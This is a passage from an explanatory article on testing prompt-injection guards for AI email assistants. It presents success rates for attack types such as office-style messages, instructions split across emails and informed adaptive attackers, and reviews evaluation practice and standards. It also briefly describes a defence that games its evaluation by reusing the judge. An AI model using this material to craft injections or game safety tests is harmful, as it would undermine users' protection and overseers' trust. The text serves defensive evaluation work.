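The judge must also be independent of the defence. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, a defence that uses the judge from the evaluation internally and rejects whatever that judge labels unsafe. Such a defence would get a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge missed. They add that people without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether an answer is harmful, so technical subjects need expert reviewers.

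### The company's report, rewritten

Suppose the company follows these steps. It adds 180 office-style attacks and a held-back family in which the attacker splits an instruction across several emails. It also hires people who know the guard's design to go after 50 documents. It can now replace "99% of attacks blocked" with this:

| Attack type | Tries per document | Successes without guard | Successes with guard | 95% interval with guard |
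|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 1 | 6 of 600 (1%) | 0 of 600 (0%) | under 0.5% |
| Public templates | 1 | 19 of 380 (5%) | 2 of 380 (0.5%) | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Office-style messages | 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 33% to 47% |
| Split across emails (held back) | 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24% to 37% |
| People who know the design | up to 10 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 55% to 82% |
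| The same people, continuing | up to 100 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 78% to 97% |

The upper limit for gibberish comes from the rule of three. At the same threshold, the guard blocks this much legitimate mail:

| Legitimate mail | Wrongly flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday messages | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Harmless messages that resemble attacks | 50 of 200 (25%) | 19% to 32% |

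A customer who read the original report might have let the assistant handle confidential mail unsupervised, but the new figures don't support that. The guard prevents about nine in ten of the template attacks that would otherwise succeed, but only a third of the office-style ones. Against informed attackers with 100 tries, it prevents one success in ten. A sensible customer might still buy it to stop copied attacks, but would also require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. A customer whose staff often write about security might decide that the guard blocks too much of their mail.

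If the threat model had included only people who copy public templates, the original report would have been roughly right about the risk, though it would still have overstated the guard's contribution. The intervals account only for chance, and better attackers could raise the figures in the last two rows.

### The cost of testing, and the use of old attacks

Expert attacks take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who broke the image defences of 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. They therefore urge developers to publish their code and trained models. In 2019 they counted only one paper that re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

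The results are also hard to compare. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it and mostly followed the developers' own test, so they warn against ranking the defences by the attacks' success rates. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, which may make a test impossible to repeat.

AutoAttack lets researchers compare defences for image classifiers without designing a new attack for each one. It combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and adjusts their settings automatically. A defence fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. But AutoAttack covers only limited changes to pixels. A bad result is enough to reject a defence, while a good one shows only that the defence is worth testing with a custom attack.

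Developers can also end up optimising for any fixed test, or the test can go out of date. Google had 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had used only these prompts, since adaptive attacks succeeded up to 94.6% of the time.

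There is no official pass mark for how much testing is enough. In January 2026 CAISI was still collecting advice on how to measure the security of AI agents, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). AISI leaves the decision to developers, but asks them to justify it in writing, show the reasoning to outsiders and reassess the defence regularly as new jailbreaks appear. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but the standard covers which defences companies should have, all of them already in use somewhere, not how to test them. Carlini and colleagues warn against following even their own checklist blindly, because a useless defence could meet every item on it and some of the strongest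 defences they knew of did not.

Static attack sets are still useful as a first screen, because it doesn't take expert testers to break a defence that fails against old attacks. They also catch regressions, which are faults that an update introduces into something that used to work. After each update, the developer can rerun the same attacks and look for any that used to fail and now succeed. The overall success rate can hide regressions, because an update that fixes ten weaknesses and creates ten others can leave it unchanged.

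A developer should collect the attacks for such a set from the models that are hardest to break. In the competition data, attacks that had beaten the most robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The set also needs maintenance. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, the public test they used, which included fixing errors in its scenarios and adding serious attack goals, such as stealing all of a user's files.
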